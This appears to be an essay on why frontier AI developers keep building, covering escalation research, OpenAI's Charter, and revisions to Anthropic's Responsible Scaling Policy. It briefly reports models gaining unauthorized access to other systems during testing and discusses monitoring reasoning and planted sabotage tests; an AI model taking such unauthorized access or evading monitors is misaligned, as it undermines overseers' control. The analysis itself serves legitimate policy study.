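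The argument for taking part in AI development leaves the pace open, but Anthropic's business plan may not. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, reads the company's S-1 as putting recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, at the core of that plan. On his reading, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If the mission requires a place at the frontier, and staying there requires self-improving AI, then the mission justifies a fast and risky technical course. Anthropic acknowledges the risk in the same filing, warning that with models contributing to its research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as Boston 25 News reports.

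### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter sets a much more specific condition for giving up the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefits everyone, so stepping aside would be a way of carrying out the mission and not an admission of failure.

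The Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI names no outside judge of whether a rival is safety-conscious or how close it is, and it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It applies only when someone else is ahead, so it gives OpenAI no reason to stop if OpenAI is in front and its own models look dangerous. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective. Anthropic is an obvious candidate for such a rival, and OpenAI has kept competing with it. Mowshowitz judged in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, although having the best model doesn't necessarily put a company within two years of AGI.

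The clause's current status is unclear. Altman's principles, dated April 26, 2026, don't contain it, and Euronews reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the clause intact, though OpenAI had stopped presenting the clause as a guide to its decisions. When it introduced its public policy agenda that month, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work. Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, but the April document doesn't explain why it leaves the clause out.

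Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This could apply while OpenAI is in the lead, a case the Charter missed, but it has no trigger. It is also hard to say what would count against building under the principle of universal prosperity. If AI failed to make most people better off, OpenAI could answer that computing power was still too scarce and expensive.

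### Shoreham, Intel and Meta

Money and identity usually push a company in the same direction, so we can't tell from its persistence which of them mattered. Older cases from other industries help to the extent that the two pushed in different directions.

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, is a standard example of escalation, in which people keep investing in a failing course of action. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion, and the company then abandoned the plant without operating it. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, studied the case because almost all earlier research on escalation had looked at individuals rather than organizations. They concluded that the case supported a model in which escalation develops over time.

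There are signs of something like identity at Shoreham. The company also considered nuclear plants elsewhere on Long Island, and News 12 quotes Patrick Halpin, a former county executive, recalling of nuclear power that "this was the future". But the whole industry believed that, and the company also had a financial motive, since a utility that gives up on a half-built plant may be unable to charge its customers for it. The way the project ended doesn't show whether identity or money kept the company going either. *Nuclear power plant siting decisions* (2019), a review of the history, attributes the ending to intense public opposition, in which the state's governor played a key role. Local people feared above all that they couldn't evacuate safely in an emergency, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had made this fear more urgent. The company doesn't seem to have lost faith in nuclear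 power. It gave up the plant after outsiders blocked it, in a negotiated agreement with the state that made leaving affordable by passing much of the cost to customers through higher bills.

Intel is a more informative case because its finances and its identity favored different courses. The company pioneered DRAM, the memory chips that hold the data a computer is working on, and historically saw itself as "the DRAM company", according to Burgelman (1991), in *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's*. By the end of the 1970s, about a dozen competitors had caught up. Even so, "Intel still stood for memories", as Andy Grove, then Intel's president, wrote in a passage that Commoncog quotes.

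Intel moved resources out of memory chips before it changed its official strategy. It had limited factory capacity and assigned it largely by the profit each wafer, or slice of silicon, would bring in. If a wafer of memory chips earned $100 and a wafer of microprocessors earned $300, the microprocessors got the capacity. Middle managers who followed this rule month after month moved production away from memory, while top management still treated memory as central to the company. *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (Burgelman, 2005) describes how, at the end of 1984, top management faced the question of whether to leave the memory business. They decided to leave in 1985.

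Grove later recalled how he and Gordon Moore, the chief executive, decided to take Intel out of the memory business. He asked Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered that the newcomer would get out of memories, and Grove asked why the two of them shouldn't do it themselves. If a newcomer with the same figures would have left at once, something other than the figures was holding Grove and Moore back, possibly Intel's identity or their own responsibility for past choices.

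So identity at Intel seems to have delayed the announcement more than the shift in resources. I would be careful about applying this to AI developers, though.

Intel had a growing microprocessor business to move into, and it was already more profitable than the memory chips Intel was leaving. Anthropic has no comparable second business, and its leaders choose how much compute goes to training.

Meta tied its identity to a strategy more publicly than either of the others. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to show its commitment to the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Leadership IQ's *The Sunk Cost Fallacy* estimates that the company has since lost $70 billion to $77 billion on the metaverse, and treats the new name as an example of identity making sunk costs harder to ignore. After investors objected, Meta planned to cut the metaverse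 budget by about 30 percent. Leadership IQ dates this to December 2024, but news outlets reported the planned cuts in December 2025, about four years after the name change.

Those four years could reflect attachment to the new identity, or equally an honest forecast that virtual worlds would take a decade to pay off. The division responsible for the losses also makes smart glasses, which Meta has kept backing. Investors couldn't force Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to change course, because he controls a majority of the votes. He scaled back the project anyway, and Meta kept its name, so a company can apparently cut back the project it named itself after without formally giving up the identity.

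Chulkov (2021) summarizes earlier research suggesting that a change of management can stop an escalating investment because the new managers aren't responsible for the original decision. But at Intel and Meta, leaders who had backed the old course wound it down themselves. That is mildly encouraging for developers whose founders are likely to stay in control for years.

### How a safety identity can make stopping easier

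An identity built on safety can also push a developer toward stopping, because it creates pressures that a company with no history of talking about safety would not face. Staff who joined to make AI safe may leave if the company ignores a danger, and they are expensive to replace. Leaders who have publicly promised caution face awkward questions if they then act without it.

OpenAI's decision to pause some model work in August 2026 offers some support for this view. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Altman defended the pause by writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without a pause. The company had recently lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, its former head of mission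 alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Freedman is an outsider, and Axios doesn't give the reasons for the departures. Altman's remark shows that a past statement was useful for explaining the pause, but not that it caused it. The threat of losing safety researchers gives managers a reason to listen to them, but once they leave, fewer people remain inside to object the next time.

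Anthropic's behavior that month fits poorly with a simple version of the theory. It had traditionally been more cautious in public than OpenAI, yet a few days before OpenAI's announcement it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Its safeguards may really have been better. A company known for its safeguards may also find it especially hard to say they aren't good enough. If so, a safety identity could make the company that prides itself most on safety more likely to continue, and a company with a reputation to repair more likely to stop.

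### Whether identity predicts anything

Identity may not be a real explanation if it can account for both a pause and a refusal to pause. An observer could reason in a circle by inferring a strong identity from the fact that a company carried on, then using that identity to explain why it did. Staw (1981) raised a similar worry about escalation, asking whether it is a real error or a label that people attach to decisions that turned out badly.

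Sleesman and colleagues wrote in their 2012 meta-analysis that the US government's rescue of the insurer AIG had some of the hallmarks of escalation, because an initial $85 billion had grown to $172 billion. But by the end of 2012 the government had sold its last AIG shares and come out about $22.7 billion ahead.

Brockner (1992) defines an escalation situation more strictly, as one that involves repeated decisions, negative feedback about earlier spending, uncertainty about success and a real choice about whether to continue. Leading AI developers meet most of these conditions, but the feedback is mixed. Commercial feedback has been mostly good, with better models and fast-growing revenue. The negative feedback concerns safety, such as the incidents in which models gained unauthorized access to other systems during testing. Anyone who thinks a developer's course is failing must therefore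 mean that it is failing on safety. A company could stay on that course because it gives safety less weight, even if it has no attachment to its identity.

If identity narratives matter much, companies with different ones should also make different choices about whether to build. Anthropic justifies building by the danger of leaving the frontier to others, and OpenAI by the prospect of prosperity for everyone. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that openly released AI is safer because more people can inspect it and no one can monopolize it. These arguments partly conflict, but all three companies kept building. The narratives may explain how each company released its models better than why it made them.

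Changes in the wording of mission statements support the same conclusion. OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares successive versions and shows that the 2024 one cut almost the whole text, including any mention of safety. OpenAI kept building throughout. If the stated mission were what held it on course, such large changes should have made some visible difference to whether it built. *Rethinking Project Escalation* (Berente, Salge and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in 15 published cases of failing software projects, which continued while decision-makers drew on different kinds of justification at different stages.

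A defender of the identity explanation can reply that an organization's identity is more than its official wording. OpenAI's staff may see themselves as the people who build AGI, whatever the mission statement says that year. This version predicts that an organization's attachment to its course should survive a change of leaders. If the attachment came instead from the old chief executive's personal responsibility, a new one should be freer to change course. Anthropic is unlikely to provide this test soon, because its founders expect to stay in control.

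A credible agreement for all the leading developers to slow down would be a better test. Anthropic's stated argument would then favor slowing down, because powerful AI would no longer arrive at the same speed whatever Anthropic did. Fear of losing to rivals would also largely disappear. If Anthropic still resisted terms it could verify, the more likely reason would be its contracts, its shareholders or an attachment to being the one that builds powerful AI.

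## The opposing case that written plans create commitment

A developer could have contracts, shareholders and a sense of mission without writing down how it plans to reach superintelligence safely. People who defend leaving such plans unwritten think writing one would commit the developer further. Even if everyone is rational about past spending, a detailed plan can change what they look for, what they work on and what they can abandon without embarrassment.

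Suppose a developer publishes a plan to catch dangerous behavior by reading the reasoning its models write before they act. It hires a monitoring team, judges the team by how much it catches and tells governments that the method works. Later models then reason in a form that people can't read. The developer should probably look for another method, but the team's targets, the managers' budgets and the company's public statements are all based on the old one. A developer with only a general intention to watch its models would have less to undo.

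Some of this commitment would exist without a written plan, since a team and a budget can be enough to keep a method going. To show that writing matters, we need evidence that people who write a decision down behave differently from people who only make one.

### Pilots who press on

The idea of plan continuation bias comes largely from aviation research. Orasanu, Martin and Davison (2001), in *Cognitive and Contextual Factors in Aviation Accidents*, studied decision errors in 37 major US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 to which the crew's actions had contributed. The most common error was continuing with the original plan despite signs that it should change, for instance by landing in a storm when the crew could have waited or gone elsewhere.

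They suggested several reasons for this. The signs of danger are often ambiguous, and weather can worsen gradually, so no single observation forces a decision. Pilots who have landed safely in similar conditions may underestimate the risk. Delays cost the airline money and annoy passengers, and a busy crew has little time to work out an alternative. AI developers could face a similar situation. Dangerous abilities can also improve gradually, and each new model may look only slightly riskier than the last, which caused no disaster.

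However, we can learn little from this research about whether writing a plan down creates commitment. Airline crews all fly to a filed plan, so there is no comparison group without one. A crew with an unwritten destination would have the same schedule and the same fuel. Accident records also leave out the crews who continued in similar weather and landed safely, so they can't show how often continuing was a mistake.

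Airlines have responded to the problem with more written rules. A typical rule requires the crew to abandon the landing and go around if the plane is not at the right speed and on the right path by 1,000 feet above the runway. In a 2017 study, the Flight Safety Foundation found that crews went around in only about 3 percent of the approaches that broke such rules, even though continuing put their own lives at risk.

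### Writing down a judgment

A much older experiment does isolate the effect of writing. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard asked 101 students at New York University to say which of three lines matched another line in length. Each student also learned the answers of three other people, who were unanimously and obviously wrong on 24 of the 36 cards.

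In one version of the experiment, students sat behind partitions and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel. Some wrote down their own judgment before the lights came on. The groups differed a good deal in how often they then gave the same wrong answer as the others:

| What students did before seeing the others' answers | Average errors copied from the others |
|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 |
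| Wrote on an erasable pad and wiped it after each card | 3.90 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet, which they later threw away | 1.37 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet, which they gave to the experimenter | 1.38 |

Writing on the erasable pad reduced copied errors by about a third, and writing on paper by more than three quarters. Students who sat face to face with the others averaged 7.08 errors if they wrote nothing and 2.52 if they signed a sheet. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that the unsigned sheet worked as well as the signed one because students felt that others could see what they had written. If so, much of the effect comes from having an audience, and a published plan should bind the people who wrote it more than a private memo would.

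This is good evidence that writing something down makes people stick to it, but here that made them more accurate. Their first judgment was right, the pressure came from people who were wrong, and the lines never changed. A safety team that has written "we should not release this model yet" might similarly hold out better against colleagues who want to sell it. The worry about detailed plans applies instead when the first judgment was wrong or has become wrong, and the people who disagree have evidence.

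The results also give that worry some support. Deutsch and Gerard distinguished conforming to meet others' expectations from treating their answers as evidence. Students behind partitions had less reason to worry about others' expectations, so some of their errors probably came from treating the others' answers as evidence. Writing prevented most of these errors too, so it may have made students less willing to learn from other people. The partitions didn't fully separate the two influences, because some students didn't realize that their answers were anonymous.

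### Writing down a limit

People can also write down the conditions under which they will give up. Experiments on escalation suggest that doing so makes them less likely to persist in a failing course, contrary to what critics of detailed plans fear.

Brockner, Shaw and Rubin (1979), in *Factors Affecting Withdrawal from an Escalating Conflict*, gave participants some money and a chance to win a jackpot. Participants had to keep spending to stay in the game, so they could easily lose more than the prize was worth. Those who set a limit in advance tended to spend less, particularly if they had told the experimenter what it was. Participants also spent less when they had to choose actively to continue than when the game went on until they stopped it.

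*Deescalation Strategies* (1992), by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, reports a version closer to business. Business students played a manager at a drinks company who had backed one of two new beers, learned that it had sold badly and then divided more money between the two. One group had minimum targets, set before the results came in, and missing them was supposed to lead to a change of policy. These students put less money into the failing beer. Students who were judged on how well they made the decision, rather than on how it turned out, also put less into it. Like Staw's earlier experiment, which started the research on escalation, this one used an imaginary scenario, so the result has some of the same weaknesses.

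Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) tested two kinds of if-then plan in *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*. Participants chose a strategy for a task and then received disappointing feedback. Those who had planned to switch strategies if this happened switched more readily than people who had only the general goal of using the best strategy, but they also switched when their results had recently started to improve. Others had planned to stop and think about how the strategy was going. They took the improvement into account and were less willing to switch when their results were getting better.

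These experiments suggest that the effect of writing depends on what people write. A developer might write "we will control our models by reading their reasoning" or "if our monitors miss more than 5 of 100 planted sabotage attempts, we will stop using the model for research." If the monitors start to fail, a developer that wrote the first sentence has to contradict itself to change course, so the wish to look consistent holds it to its method. If it wrote the second, the same wish pushes it to drop the method. This is an inference from separate studies, because no experiment described here compared the two kinds of writing directly. A detailed plan could also contain both kinds of sentence, a possibility that critics of such plans rarely consider.

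Stopping rules are easier to follow in laboratory experiments than in AI development. Participants in a spending game can't argue about whether they have reached their limit, and they lose almost nothing by quitting. An AI developer must decide for itself whether its model has crossed a line, could lose billions of dollars by stopping, and can rewrite the rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of a stopping rule under these conditions.

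### Anthropic's scaling policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. If Anthropic's models improved faster than its safeguards, the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in a passage quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records:

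| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | More flexible tests, six months between evaluations instead of three, a broader escape clause |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research, no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | A security standard that no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general commitment to pause, new public goals and Risk Reports |
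| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Two revisions of the AI research threshold, more power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |

The early changes were small, and Anthropic gave a reason for each. Anthropic (2026) reported in its public log of changes that, as of October 2024, it had found a few cases in which it fell short of its own requirements. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter deadline had led teams to run tests often when they could have been improving them.

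The change in March 2025 affected the pause commitment more directly. Anthropic had originally promised that by the time it built models at one safety level, it would have defined the tests for the next. In an earlier online argument, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had cited this promise as evidence that the policy contained real conditions for halting. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1, explaining that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. Less than two months later, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, without the advance definition of ASL-4 that it had promised.

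Judging whether a model had crossed a threshold also became harder. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the threshold the policy called AI R&D-4. It added that confidently ruling out this capability was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold.

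Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped this language. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its rivals did, but it turned the more demanding safeguards for future models, such as security strong enough to stop theft by most governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. One reason it gave was that rivals would overtake it if it paused alone.

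Version 3.4 keeps two narrower commitments to delay until Anthropic's own safeguards are good enough. The first applies if Anthropic is about to build a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is clear or strong, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know.

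### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and has given the fullest defense of it. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and in 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to develop and promote the idea of responsible scaling policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother is the company's chief executive. His household has a large financial interest in the company, which is a reason to be careful with his account. But he is criticizing a kind of policy he helped invent, and he describes internal problems that outsiders would have had trouble discovering.

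Karnofsky says he never expected these policies to make a company pause by itself for long. He hoped they would push companies to build safeguards quickly, give governments tested practices to turn into law, and create more agreement about the risks. He thinks the first hope partly came true. Anthropic became much better at blocking jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) aimed at getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Besides a good filter, this required many teams to run the filter on Anthropic's products, keep its cost down, deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocked, and persuade partner companies to use it. Most of these people had other priorities, but because of the written policy, they all knew that the company's leaders wanted this done.

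Karnofsky is less favorable about the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to focus on protecting its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and especially on limiting how fast data could leave its network. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort from many duller improvements that would have made the company more secure in general. Staff also disagreed about what the written standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against technically skilled employees with permission to use the weights, while others thought it required much less.

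The policy worked worst for the higher safety levels. Staff generally understood these levels to require protection against theft by governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. The goal therefore gave people little guidance. They could try long shots that would probably waste effort, or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline didn't arrive.

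He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the thresholds. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one, its own policy would require a pause that could badly damage the company, and he expected the pause to bring little public benefit. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen without anyone lying. Let p be the chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Let H be the harm from failing to declare it when it has, and C the cost of declaring it when it has not. A company that weighs both mistakes should declare a crossing when

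p > C ÷ (C + H)

If H is $9 billion and C is $1 billion, the company should declare whenever the chance is above 10 percent. If declaring triggers a long pause that raises C to $36 billion, it should wait until the chance is above 80 percent. The evidence about the model is the same in both cases, but the long pause makes the company require much stronger evidence before it declares. A stopping rule can therefore make a company less likely to give the warning that the rule depends on, and this matters most when tests are ambiguous. According to Anthropic (2026), its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either.

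Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Version 3.0 accordingly introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself on but doesn't promise to meet. He admits that staff have questioned whether these goals can be as powerful without the threat of a delay. He answers that even under the old policy, most of the pressure came from everyone knowing that the company's leaders had publicly backed a goal.

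There is some early evidence that written plans create commitment. One goal in Anthropic's safety roadmap was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by its target date of January 1, 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on October 6, 2026. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be, but it suggests that staff took a non-binding goal seriously.

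Karnofsky also predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once honesty no longer triggered a pause. Something close to a test of this came in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. By then, meeting the threshold meant that Anthropic had observed, or expected, AI doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic based its judgment on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The day before, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold on its own, though it was uncertain.

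Under the old policy, as Karnofsky understood it, a similar finding would have required security that Anthropic couldn't build without stopping. Under the new policy, crossing the threshold calls for work such as ambitious security projects, close monitoring of AI development and an outside review of its Risk Reports. Anthropic declared the crossing about nine months after removing the stricter requirement, which fits Karnofsky's argument. But its models had also improved enormously, and outsiders were watching. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' investigation of Anthropic, thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic might have found it hard to defend a denial under either policy.

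### Whether the policy ever bound Anthropic

Critics reply that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. The policy always allowed revisions, and the pause was in principle conditional from the start because of an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided Anthropic admitted the danger and pressed the US government to regulate.

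Some employees described Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in much stronger terms. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects several disputes about the policy. In one, someone complained that it didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Hubinger replied that anyone who had read it could see the conditions. He has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, and that he never claimed Anthropic couldn't move them.

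The difference matters because people acted on the stronger reading. Mowshowitz argues that many people concerned about AI accepted the policy as a compromise, tolerating Anthropic's building powerful models because it had promised to stop if it couldn't make them safe. Some chose jobs or defended the company on that basis. Even if Anthropic never meant to be bound, it benefited from their belief that it was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, commented that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

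Not all of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the commitment. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between breaking the rule and pausing. But he now regards the company's policies as statements of intent, and he has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if it ever takes a long and costly pause.

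Karnofsky accepts that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, but he disputes that the company could revise the policy whenever it liked. He began pushing for the changes in February 2025, and Anthropic needed a year of hard work to make them. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer must propose any revision, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This procedure takes time and can protect the policy from a hasty decision by one executive, but it gives no one outside Anthropic a veto and can't prevent a change that the company's leaders have agreed on.

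Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, an organization that studies AI policy, give a more mixed assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They write that their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks an explicit promise to pause attracts criticism and perhaps attention from regulators. They expect a weaker reaction if it instead publishes a report admitting that the risk is high and releases the model anyway. They also worry that other companies, many of which copied Anthropic's policy, will loosen theirs without adding anything in return.

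Williams and Freund became more positive when they compared the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but it believed it would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, but this would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer other measures. Williams and Freund prefer this last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They would still have liked more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of staffing or spending for the goals in the Roadmap.

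Their comparison also shows that the starting point changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Under the new one, it starts with its existing safeguards and raises them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. If nobody can tell what rivals are doing, Anthropic keeps the strict standard under the old policy but the weaker one under the new policy.

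### When writing changed what Anthropic did

Both sides can cite this history. Anthropic's staff spent years building filters, limiting network traffic and writing safety reports, partly because a public document required it. Karnofsky recalls colleagues objecting to proposed changes in the safeguards because Anthropic would have to explain them in its next report. A company without a written policy would also not have needed a year to change its mind. So writing did create commitment, and some of it was the kind that opponents of detailed plans fear, because people kept working toward a standard that Karnofsky had come to think was the wrong priority.

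Yet Anthropic removed the pause commitment before ever using it. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it says it put in place without undue burden, but gave up the higher standards, which might have stopped the company for years. This is what we would expect if a written promise makes changing course somewhat harder, enough to hold a company to it through ordinary inconvenience but far from enough to make it accept a long pause.

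We can't conclude that Anthropic changed its written rule because of contracts and investors. It made the change before any model had clearly triggered a pause, and Karnofsky argues that a pause by one company would have been bad for safety. An executive worried only about revenue would have supported the same revision, so we can't tell from the decision which reason mattered more. The revision is still evidence against the idea that publishing a strict rule is enough to make a developer follow it when that would require a very large sacrifice.

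It also does little to support having no plan. When Anthropic decided that its policy was distorting its work, it wrote a new document with more specific goals and dates. Karnofsky complained that the old requirements were unachievable and too rigid, which a company can fix by writing better ones. His preferred policy resembles the reflective if-then plan in Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen's experiment, in which bad news triggers a review and people remain free to weigh all the evidence. However, the students in that experiment did not have billions of dollars at stake in the review.

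Anthropic has since slowed down without a rule requiring it to. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 the company delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Its chief executive, Amodei, still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise is broader than anything in the old policy, but it has no threshold, so outsiders couldn't tell when it required Anthropic to stop.

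## The case that competition, not lock-in, explains why developers continue

A new AI company with no data-center contracts, founding mission or written plan might still refuse to stop, because if it stopped alone, its rivals would take its customers and build the dangerous systems anyway. It might also expect better models to make money. On this view, developers respond to what their rivals are doing and what they expect to earn, and their past commitments matter little. In *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, the essayist Gwern makes a similar argument about organizations in general, suggesting that the convincing examples of sunk-cost bias in them probably have causes outside psychology, such as competition.

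Rivalry and expected profit are different explanations. If a developer continues because it fears its rivals, an agreement among all developers could stop it. A developer that continues because it expects to profit from AI would do so even without rivals, though perhaps more slowly.

### Why no developer wants to stop alone

People usually present the argument from rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. Suppose two equally advanced developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause. The table scores each outcome, with A's score first:

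| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A scores 4 by taking the lead and 3 by pausing too. If B continues, A scores 1 by keeping up and 0 by pausing. A therefore continues either way, B reasons identically, and they score 1 each when they could have scored 3 by both pausing. Again, the money A has already spent doesn't affect the choice, because it is the same whether A continues or pauses.

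The scores do not have to represent profit. A developer that cared only about safety could have the same scores if it thought the worst outcome was a careless rival in the lead.

The pressure to race depends on what the players believe about the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two states, a leader and a laggard. Both pause if they fear catastrophe enough, but both race if they care more about the winner's advantage, even if they expect the race to end in ruin. In other cases, both would rather pause but each worries that the other will race, or the leader pauses while the laggard tries to catch up. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that President Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, wins" in effect sets the winner's advantage as high as possible, which leaves the least room for an agreement.

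### Rivals who would not want a joint pause

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy, doesn't think the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would treat another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, though he declines to name them.

This alone doesn't refute the model, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side would also exploit the other's pause. The objection is stronger if some rival would rather have everyone race than have everyone pause. A company in third place might think a general pause would keep it there, or it might not believe in the danger. If B is such a company, the scores might look like this:

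| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 1 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 2 |

A's scores haven't changed, but B now gets 2 from a race and only 1 from a joint pause. B would reject an agreement that A would sign, even if B trusted A completely. To stop B, someone would have to compel it, compensate it or persuade it that the danger is real. The New Indian Express reports a similar result from the model of two states, in which the laggard stops racing if it comes to see catastrophe as worse, but not if its supply of chips falls.

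Karnofsky explains Anthropic's conduct by competition. He expects that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. But he writes that he wouldn't want the company to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like an alternative.

### The calls for a joint slowdown

In 2026 the developers began to make the collective-action argument themselves. In early June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it (Bloomberg, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*, 2026). Protesters who walked from OpenAI's San Francisco office to Anthropic's headquarters on July 11 wanted the head of every major developer to promise to pause if all the others credibly did the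 same (Sloan, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, 2026).

A petition called "Pacing the Frontier" followed on July 28, with more than 1,200 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It said companies don't slow down on their own because each is under "intense competitive pressure" not to.

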